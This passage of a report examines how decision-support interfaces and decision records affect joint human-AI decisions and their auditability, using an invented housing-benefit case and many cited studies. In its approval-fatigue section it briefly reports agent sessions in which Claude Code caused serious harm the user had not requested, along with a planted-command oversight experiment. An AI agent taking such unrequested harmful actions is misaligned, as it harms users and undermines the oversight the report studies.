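# Structured interfaces for human-AI decision support and the auditability of joint decisions

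## Joint decisions, and what the interface and the record are for

Hospitals, welfare offices and employers use AI systems to advise people who then decide. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a model's estimate of whether it shows a tumour, or a benefits officer opens a claim that a program has flagged. A *joint decision* is one that a person makes after an AI system has supplied advice, options or evidence for it. The *interface* is everything the person sees of the system's output and everything the screen asks them to enter. The *decision record* is the stored account of that exchange and the choice that followed. The interface affects the quality of the decision, and the record limits what others can later find out about it.

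In the housing-benefit case, an invented example, a payroll entry suggests that a claimant has undeclared income. The entry matches the claimant's name and birth date but not the insurance number, so it may belong to somebody else. An AI model scores three possible actions: 0.11 for continuing payment, 0.27 for requesting documents and 0.62 for suspending the benefit. The caseworker requests documents. The office has 400 flagged claims a week.

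### Recommendations, overrides and reliance

Most decision-support tools make a *recommendation* by naming the option the model rates best, here suspension. Many add an *explanation* of why, such as a note pointing to the payroll entry. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this recommendation-driven support. Miller prefers hypothesis-driven support, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and names none as best, partly because a recommendation can fix people's attention on one answer.

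An *override* is a choice that departs from the recommendation, such as the caseworker's request for documents. *Over-reliance* means following incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. Both terms depend on whether the advice is correct, so they are hard to apply when the decision is made. If the payroll entry belongs to a namesake, the caseworker avoided over-reliance by requesting documents. If it belongs to the claimant and the rules call for suspension, the same request counts as under-reliance. A high acceptance rate does not prove over-reliance, since the advice may be good.

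*Automation bias* is one cause of over-reliance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied it in airline cockpits, use the term for errors people make when they rely on an automated cue instead of searching carefully for information themselves. The two kinds are omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, where a person acts on a wrong prompt. In a 2017 experiment on drug prescribing, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. The effort of correcting a system also affects reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's mistaken suggestions less often when doing so took extra work.

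### Why the pair often does worse than its better member

On average, studies do not find *synergy*, in which a person working with AI does better than either would alone, though one might expect it of a person who can take good advice and refuse bad advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

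The average combines gains and large losses. The combination beat both the person and the AI when the person alone was stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). There was a loss when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). There was a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, it was not significantly different from zero. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to synergy.

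Those experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and screen papers and extract the data. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by an average of 0.35, or 0.20 when outlying experiments are excluded. Results vary so much between experiments in both analyses that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office, but the loss relative to the better of the two has persisted with newer AI.

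Some arithmetic shows where the loss comes from. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high, with advice from a model that was right on exactly 75% of the listings. On 20.8% of trials participants overrode correct advice, and on 9.7% they overrode wrong advice. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one lands on the right one, so the accuracy of person and AI together was

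75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%.

Accepting every piece of advice would have scored 75%. To beat the model, more than half of a person's overrides have to be correct, and here about 32% were. Random overrides would have been correct 25% of the time, so the participants could spot the model's mistakes slightly better than chance, but far too rarely to beat it. The task also gets harder as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the person has to find the one wrong answer in twenty and leave nearly all the others alone. The housing-benefit case is harder still because it has three options, so a caseworker can rightly reject suspension and still choose wrongly between the other two.

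Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, proved a general version of this for yes-or-no questions. If the shared answer stands whenever the person and the AI agree, the combination is more accurate than either alone exactly when two conditions hold: the AI is usually wrong when the person's answer prevails over its own, and the person is usually wrong when the AI's answer prevails. If the AI is more accurate than the person overall, the first condition alone determines whether the combination is more accurate than both.

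They then looked at seven clinical datasets in which clinicians gave a *first judgment* (an answer recorded before they saw the AI's), read the AI's output and made a final diagnosis. Three of the datasets showed synergy. In a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own reading over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46%). In a study of spinal X-rays, orthopaedists did so 54 times and were right 45 times (83%). The table compares four of these datasets with two tasks from a single experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The interface and the AI's accuracy were the same for both tasks.

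| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | Vaccaro and colleagues |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | Campagner and colleagues |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | Campagner and colleagues |
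| Bowel lesions on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | Campagner and colleagues |

In all seven clinical datasets, clinicians and AI together did better than either alone when the clinicians were initially better than the AI, and performed somewhere between the two when the AI was initially better. Seven datasets is a small sample, and the AI was simulated in five of them, but the pattern matches the one in the meta-analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves on it.

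Besides deferring blindly to advice, people often reject advice that is correct. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to faked videos. People who disagreed with the advice mostly kept their original answer, switching only 34% of the time when the advice was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Someone who could tell good advice from bad would show a much wider gap.

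Read narrowly, these results support removing the person wherever the AI is stronger, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that conclusion for the performance measures used in the experiments. They add that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, in which case the fair comparison is between people with AI advice and people without it, and those with advice usually do better. Experiments of this kind also require known correct answers. A benefits office does not have these when it decides a claim, and often nobody knows in advance whether the person or the AI is better at a given type of claim.

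### The synergy gap

Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, give the shortfall a name. The *synergy gap* is the distance between what people and AI systems achieve together and what they could achieve if the combination outdid both. Their argument is that most research treats the gap as an engineering problem, to be solved with clearer explanations, better-calibrated trust or a better interface, and that these cover only part of what decides whether a combination works. They list six elements that a designer has to consider together:

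- the social and organisational setting, including time pressure and who has authority;
- the designer's assumptions about how people make decisions;
- the people involved, with their expertise and their limits;
- what the AI can do and what information it can reach;
- the interaction between person and system;
- an evaluation that looks beyond accuracy.

In the housing-benefit case, the first item may well matter most. With 400 flagged claims a week, a careful explanation will change very little if nobody has time to read it. The paper grew out of workshop discussions and tests none of the six items, so it is best read as an unranked checklist. It takes a wider view of success than the meta-analysis does. On evaluation, Turchi and colleagues ask for decisions that are accurate and that people can defend and trace. They also observe that it is hard to work out who contributed what when a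 decision emerges from a long exchange between person and machine.

Some evidence suggests that conditions outside the interface matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had experimental conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people got explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), though its interval includes zero. No experiment in the set varied feedback directly, so the difference could have other causes. If feedback does help, record-keeping matters, because a caseworker can learn how often the model is wrong only if somebody stores its advice and later adds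 the outcome of the claim.

### Why the interface and the record belong together

The more familiar purpose of a record is accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007), *accountability* has two sides. One side, the *actor*, has to give reasons for what it did. The other, the *forum*, can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences as a result. In the housing-benefit case, the actor is the caseworker or the office, and the forum might be a supervisor, a court that hears the claimant's appeal or a public audit office. Openness alone does not meet the definition, because an office can publish all its data without any forum ever examining it. An *audit* is an examination of decisions and their records by someone who did not make the decisions. Auditors are a forum, though Bovens notes that many can only expose failings and suggest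 improvements, and have to leave enforcement to others.

How well a forum can question a decision depends on the material it has. The interface fixes much of that material in advance, because a record cannot contain what the interface neither showed nor asked for. Suppose the claimant complains, and an auditor wants to know whether the caseworker took the mismatched insurance number into account. If the screen reported only that the name and birth date matched, the caseworker may never have known of the mismatch, and logging cannot record a consideration that never took place. If the screen did show the mismatch but the software kept only the final choice, the auditor cannot tell this situation from the first.

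First judgments are the clearest example. The analysis by Campagner and colleagues sorts each case by whether the first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. If the first judgment isn't recorded, only four can be distinguished. An auditor can then see that a caseworker ended up with the model's wrong answer, but not whether the caseworker already held that view or gave up a correct one. Nobody can reliably recover the first judgment later, because a person who has seen the score of 0.62 can no longer say with any certainty what they would have thought without it.

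What people must record can also change what they decide. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave university students eight AI suggestions for revising a piece of their own writing. Four were sound and four contained deliberate flaws, such as invented references. In one comparison, 65 students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a reason each time. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They did not accept fewer of the sound suggestions (86%, compared with 81%).

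Many of the reasons were poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding", and some rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same reason, "Not really necessary". Requiring reasons therefore improved the decisions but produced text that was of little use to an auditor.

A general warning that someone may check is less dependable. Imposing accountability on pilots in a flight simulation had no significant effect on their performance in a study by Mosier and colleagues, whose later analyses suggested that the pilots' own sense of being accountable mattered. Rewards may work better. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who earned money for accuracy relied on the AI less and overrode it more often.

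Writing reasons also raised the median time for the eight decisions from about two minutes to about five among the students who did not just accept everything. Students revising a proposal in class differ greatly from caseworkers with 400 flagged claims a week. Caseworkers might write better reasons because a claimant's rent depends on them, or they might learn within days which phrase lets them move on to the next file.

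## Deciding how much structure a decision needs

Students spent more than twice as long on their decisions when they had to write reasons, and an office with 400 flagged claims a week does not have time for that on every file. A designer therefore has to sort decisions before designing any screens. Some decisions get a *full interface*, with evidence for and against each option, a first judgment and a written reason. Others get a *light interface*, with a short summary and a choice to confirm or change the system's output. The rest get no human review, and the system acts on its own output.

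Miller limits his proposal for hypothesis-driven support to medium- and high-stakes decisions where a person is ultimately accountable and cases are infrequent enough to leave time for exploring the options. A benefits office's decisions have the stakes and the accountability, but the office handles too many claims to explore the options for each. Sorting the claims can make that possible for some of them.

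The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, gives banks similar advice in a June 2026 consultation report. It recommends streamlined processes for low-risk uses of AI and rigorous ones for high-risk uses. A bank's board can also prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business.

### Five tests

*Stakes* are the harm a wrong decision would do, and they depend on who bears it. Wrongly suspending housing benefit can leave a tenant unable to pay the rent, while wrongly continuing it costs the office money, some of which it may recover. The stakes therefore depend on the action as much as on the claim, and an office could reasonably require a person to decide every suspension but not every continuation.

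*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the decision, and how much harm it does first. The office can repay a suspended benefit but cannot undo an eviction that followed. Designers can sometimes make an action more reversible. For example, if a suspension takes effect only ten days after a letter goes out, the claimant has time to say that the payroll entry belongs to somebody else.

*Frequent* decisions become routine, which weakens review, but they also give the office enough cases to measure how often the model is wrong, which makes automation easier to justify. Rare decisions provide little such data, so a careful person may be the only safeguard.

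*Time available* depends on both the deadline and the workload. An ambulance dispatcher has seconds and may need a plain recommendation. A payroll mismatch can wait several days, so the caseworker is limited by workload. More staff or fewer flags would fix that, but extra staff would not extend the dispatcher's deadline.

The last test is whether the person *knows anything the system does not*. A caseworker may remember that a claimant complained last year about being confused with someone with the same name. Someone who sees only the fields the model has processed is much less likely to improve on its answer. Private knowledge is an obvious way to meet the condition Campagner and colleagues proved for improving on a stronger AI.

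Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of how often people have such knowledge. It examined 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. The true share could be much lower, because an AI model classified the reasons and a correction does not always involve private knowledge. If caseworkers keep supplying the same fact, the office should probably add it to the system's data.

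The tests can conflict, and none of these sources offers a formula for combining them. A sensible starting point is to let high stakes combined with poor reversibility outweigh the other tests. Under this rule, the housing-benefit case gets the full interface, because the model's output favours suspension and the insurance number does not match. A claim whose payroll entry matches a job the claimant has already declared could continue without review, because the stakes are low, the office can reopen the claim, and a caseworker has little to add.

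### Dividing a week's work

Suppose a caseworker spends seven minutes on each flagged claim:

400 × 7 = 2,800 minutes, or 46.7 hours a week.

That is more than one full-time post, and seven minutes may still be too short for a difficult claim. Fifteen minutes for every claim would take 100 hours. If the office instead gives 80 claims fifteen minutes and the other 320 three minutes, the total is

80 × 15 + 320 × 3 = 2,160 minutes, or 36 hours a week.

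The saving comes from the 320 claims that get three minutes each. Three minutes is enough to read a summary and make a choice, but not to open the original payroll record, read the claimant's letters or call the employer. The caseworker can catch mistakes visible on the screen but will miss most others. The caseworker also has no time for a first judgment or a considered reason, so an auditor will learn what the caseworker chose but very little about why.

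It is safer for the office to pick the 80 claims using facts such as a partial identity match, or a proposal to stop somebody's rent, than to pick those where the model is least certain, because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. If a namesake's record happened to match on more fields, the score for suspension might rise from 0.62 to 0.95, and the claim would go to the three-minute group when it most needed attention.

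A random check is also worthwhile, because without it the office can't estimate how often the model's advice is wrong. Spending fifteen minutes instead of three on 20 randomly chosen claims a week adds four hours, which brings the total to 40. If the advice is wrong on 5% of the 320, a sample of 20 would contain one error on average, and about a third of weekly samples would contain none. After thirteen weeks the office would have checked 260 claims and could make a rough estimate that the error rate is between 2% and 8%.

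### Approval fatigue

Three-minute reviews can also deteriorate with repetition. The clearest recent figures come from *AI agents*, systems that take actions such as running commands or deleting files. Many agents ask the user's permission before each action. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to grant such requests without examining them, after seeing many that were harmless. (Clinicians who dismiss most of their computer's drug alerts show a similar habit in reverse.)

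*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the figure proves little by itself. A controlled experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

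Anthropic also ran an automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

These testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support making the automated check the default. Its data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may differ from those who don't.

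The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan combines many steps into one decision, when changing course is still easy. Some of those rejections may reflect taste more than vigilance, but they show that people do not approve everything they see. A benefits office would probably do better to ask caseworkers one substantive question per claim than to have them tick boxes confirming that they checked the name, birth date and number.

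People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In the study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step, but watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

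That may be a sensible way to supervise one long programming task, but it works poorly for a queue of unrelated claims, where there is no continuous activity to watch and a suspension may take effect before anyone notices a mistake. The risks also differ. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample appeared irreversible, so most errors could still be repaired.

### How much to record

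Designers can similarly vary how much they record. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a standard format for decision records, the Decision Event Schema, with three levels of detail. The record sizes given in the paper are estimates, not measurements.

| Level | When to use it | What it keeps | Size per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | Every decision | Time, type of decision, result, whether a person overrode the system | 200–500 bytes |
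| Sampled | Decisions that cross a threshold, such as high risk or low confidence | The above, plus the inputs and a shortened account of the logic | 2–5 KB |
| Full | High-stakes or anomalous decisions | All inputs, the rules or model details, links to other systems, quality measures and any override | 5–20 KB |

Each record also includes its level, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from one that has lost information. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, Solozobov recommends at least the sampled level for every decision, and the full level when a person overrides the system or a threshold alert occurs. The housing-benefit case would get a full record, because the caseworker requested documents instead of suspending payment.

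The levels exist because detailed logging slows down systems that make thousands of decisions a second, such as those that screen card payments for fraud. A benefits office does not have this problem. At 20 KB each, 400 full records need only 8 MB of storage a week. Even at three records a second, the lowest speed Solozobov estimates for full records, the software could write them all in little more than two minutes. The office can save its caseworkers' time with a light interface and still keep all the data the software has on each claim, though privacy may be a reason to keep less.

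Offices that do need levels should choose the triggers carefully. "Sampled" here means that a decision crossed a threshold, not that it was picked at random. These records cannot show how often routine decisions go wrong, because routine decisions have short records. Overrides are also a biased trigger, because over-reliance occurs only when the caseworker does not override the model. An auditor with full records of overrides and brief records of acceptances would have plenty of evidence about caseworkers who disagreed with the model but very little about those who accepted its mistakes.

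### Doubts about the human reviewer

Some regulators and practitioners think this effort is misdirected. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a person to review every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic", as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters. She added that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, which quotes the remark. A month earlier, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the Financial Stability Board considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

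Firms have said similar things. At meetings with banks and insurers described in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what AI systems can bring about. They also considered it impractical to validate complex models by tracing how inputs lead to outputs. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member warned that errors may become hard to detect as adoption grows, and that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time. These participants were not speaking for the Bank, and firms have an obvious interest in cheaper controls, but the experiment with planted commands supports their argument.

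That experiment was close to a worst case for human review. The testers faced long runs of similar requests in an unfamiliar environment, and nothing suggests they knew anything the automated check did not. The dangerous commands were also the kind that such a check can recognise. It might miss a payroll entry that belongs to someone else with the same name, because the entry looks like any other and the evidence against it may be in a letter that no system has processed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

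Testing also needs correct answers, and in a benefits office somebody has to establish those by investigating claims properly. The 20 random checks a week are a form of testing that depends on this work. An office that accepts responsibility for its overall error rate still needs to review individual cases, because it may still owe a claimant an explanation of why her payment stopped.

The doubts are most persuasive for the 320 quick reviews, which take 16 hours a week. If caseworkers catch as little there as Anthropic's testers did late in a session, the office is paying mostly for the appearance of a human decision. Caseworkers could instead use those 16 hours for 64 more fifteen-minute reviews. The other 256 claims would get no review, but under a rule against automatic suspension, their payments could not be stopped without a person's decision. The office can find out which arrangement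 is better by copying the experiment. It would put some claims with known false matches into the quick queue, make sure no real claimant is affected, and count how many the caseworkers catch.

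## Choosing whether and when the AI recommends

The housing-benefit case is one of the 80 claims a week that get a fifteen-minute review. The office still has to decide what the caseworker sees during that review, in particular whether the screen shows the model's recommendation to suspend. If it does, the recommendation can appear before or after the caseworker has formed a view.

### Four designs

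With a *plain recommendation*, the caseworker opens the claim, sees that the model recommends suspending payment, and accepts or overrides the recommendation. Nothing on the screen helps the caseworker judge whether the model is right.

A *recommendation with an explanation* adds the model's reasons. These usually support the recommended option, so the screen may not show the mismatched insurance number.

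*Evaluative AI*, Miller's name for hypothesis-driven support, lets the caseworker open any of the three actions and read the evidence for and against it, but the AI makes no recommendation. The matching name and birth date support suspension, while the mismatched number counts against it and supports requesting documents.

With a *first judgment*, the caseworker records a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, and can then keep or change that choice. This is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about a case before they can adopt the AI's answer. Other forms make people wait 30 seconds for the recommendation, or show it only if they ask.

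### Miller's argument for evaluative AI

Miller starts from the way people explain surprising events. In what the philosopher Charles Peirce called *abductive reasoning*, a person notices something unexpected, thinks of possible explanations, looks for evidence for and against them, and settles on the one that fits best, at least until new evidence turns up. A caseworker looking at the payroll entry might think that the claimant has started a job, that somebody with the same name has, or that an employer has entered the wrong details. If the model recommends suspending payment, the caseworker also has to work out why the model produced that recommendation and whether its reasoning is sound. An explanation helps with that, but a caseworker who fully understands the model may still not know whose wages these are.

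Miller also argues that recommendations encourage *fixation*, in which people look for evidence for one hypothesis without considering the others. Wrong recommendations can also make people much less accurate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

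Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show the caseworker the mismatched insurance number, but a screen could do that and also recommend suspension.

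The argument is also about who controls which options get examined. Explanations often cover only why the system chose its recommended option over another. They don't help a caseworker who has ruled out the recommended option, suspension, and is choosing between continuing payment and requesting documents. Evaluative AI lets the caseworker compare any two options. It can also shorten a long list without recommending one option, as in Miller's sketch of a skin-cancer tool that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses.

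Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options takes more effort than checking one answer. His comparison also shows that none of the designs, including evaluative AI, helps people judge how much each outcome matters to those it affects, which is an important gap for a benefits office.

Designers also need a way to generate the evidence. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using computational argumentation, which represents claims and the arguments for and against them in a form that software can evaluate. The work is a position paper that sets out a research agenda, so it does not show whether people would make better decisions with such a system.

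### The case for recommending

Withholding advice can make decisions worse when the adviser is good. If a model is right on 90 of every 100 claims and caseworkers alone are right on 75, hiding its answer could mean as many as 15 fewer correct decisions per 100 claims. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those who could consult a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, which Medical Economics summarised, argues that human oversight is likely to worsen the results of stronger medical AI, in line with what Vaccaro and colleagues found.

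The physicians had access to the model but still scored far below it, so access alone wasn't enough. But the trial did not compare showing the model's answer with hiding it, and the physicians might have resisted a plain recommendation too.

Recommendations are also quick to read, which matters most in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested them with 35 clinicians from six health systems. Each clinician worked through 12 simulated cases under time pressure, deciding whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. Some cases had no AI support. In others, a display summarised the findings and highlighted abnormal readings, either alone or followed by recommendations that were right 75% of the time.

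The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.79 to 1.98). Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

This result favours recommending, but the two displays did not differ significantly, and the recommendations may not account for the whole gain. Clinicians often settled on an answer before a recommendation appeared. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases due to end with a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases with only a summary, although the two displays worked the same way up to that point. Clinicians were also about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right, which suggests they were not simply following it. The summary did not sort the findings into evidence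 for and against each option, so the experiment did not directly test evaluative AI.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Towards the New XAI*, asking 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. A model had predicted the prices from six features, such as age and location, and the researchers picked the houses so that the model was wrong on exactly half.

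The evidence came from a formula called the *weight of evidence*:

weight = log [P(feature if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(feature if it is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose an insurance number fails to match in 5% of claims where the income is the claimant's and in 60% of claims where it is someone else's. A mismatch then has a weight of ln(0.05 ÷ 0.60), or about −2.5, for the hypothesis that the income is the claimant's.

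One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence but not the prediction. The last group saw the evidence on all three prices but no prediction. The *Brier score* in the table measures the squared gap between people's stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better.

| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence on the hidden prediction | Evidence on every price |
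|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

People who saw evidence on every price made the best judgments and took about 18 minutes for the whole task, no longer than the others. Hiding the prediction while still explaining it was a poor compromise. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing, and those shown only the explanation often ignored the evidence because they could not tell which price it supported.

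Evidence on every option can still mislead people. For one house, all the evidence on a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

A model that is wrong half the time also flatters any design that makes people less likely to follow it. Compared with the recommendation, evidence on every price prevented about 20.6 agreements per 100 wrong predictions, and lost about 6.6 per 100 correct ones. If those rates stayed the same for a model that is right a proportion *a* of the time, gains and losses would balance when

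20.6 × (1 − a) = 6.6 × a, which gives a = 0.76.

Above roughly 76% accuracy, showing the recommendation would produce more correct decisions than withholding it. That figure assumes that everyone who avoids a wrong prediction chooses the right price. If only half did, it would fall to about 61%. People may also behave differently with a better model, so an office could not adopt either number as a threshold. Still, the more accurate the AI, the weaker the case for withholding its answer, unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

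### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Two interfaces can produce the same number of mistakes but different kinds. *Signal detection theory* separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. Suppose caseworkers examine 100 payroll entries that belong to the claimant and 100 that belong to somebody else. The *hit rate* is the share of the claimants' own entries that caseworkers correctly attribute to them. The *false alarm rate* is the share of other people's entries that caseworkers wrongly attribute to the claimant. The two measures are

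sensitivity: d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so Z(0.50) is 0 and Z(0.80) is 0.84. A higher d′ means people distinguish the two situations better. A positive c means they demand strong evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means they say yes on weak evidence.

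With a hit rate of 0.80 and a false alarm rate of 0.20, sensitivity (d′) is 1.68 and c is 0. If a new interface raises the hit rate to 0.88 and the false alarm rate to 0.30, sensitivity hardly changes, at 1.70, but c falls to −0.33. Accuracy also hardly changes, from 160 correct answers out of 200 to 158, but the caseworkers now attribute a stranger's wages to 30 claimants instead of 20.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for this kind of shift. Their 290 participants, members of the UK public, judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them misleading. Each person did ten training rounds with feedback and ten test rounds without it. Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of four AI designs. The designs used outputs from the language model GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time.

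Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. Participants given a plain recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision, and those who explored evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds. The criterion was lower in every group that saw a recommendation.

| Design | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
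| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The threshold dropped most in the group that received an explanation with the recommendation, and tools for exploring alternatives did not cancel the recommendation's effect. These results count against a screen that recommends suspension and lists the contrary evidence beside it. The threshold also fell between training and testing in the groups with a plain or explained recommendation, so it may keep drifting as people get used to a system.

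Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on how cautious people already are. Their participants started out very cautious, with an estimated baseline c of 1.16. Even the largest drop left c at about 0.82, so they still demanded more evidence than a neutral judge would, and the lower threshold meant they missed fewer real themes. In a benefits office, though, a lower threshold for believing that someone has undeclared income means stopping more people's rent by mistake.

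The designs may also differ less than these results suggest. The reported comparisons are with the group that had no AI, and the gap between evidence alone and a plain recommendation is only 0.10, with standard errors of 0.06 on each estimate. Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task did not affect the criterion, and conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But they tested laypeople on word puzzles, and professionals may behave differently in their own field.

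### Judging first

People are asked to judge first so that they don't use the AI's recommendation as their starting point. The order seems to matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view.

Early experiments with cognitive forcing were mildly encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it with members of the public. By Miller's account, cognitive forcing slightly reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve task performance, and participants liked these designs least. Le and colleagues point to another drawback in studies of radiologists, who were less likely to use the AI's advice when they judged first, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

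*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, reports a more discouraging trial. In it, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise theirs. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers so that its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

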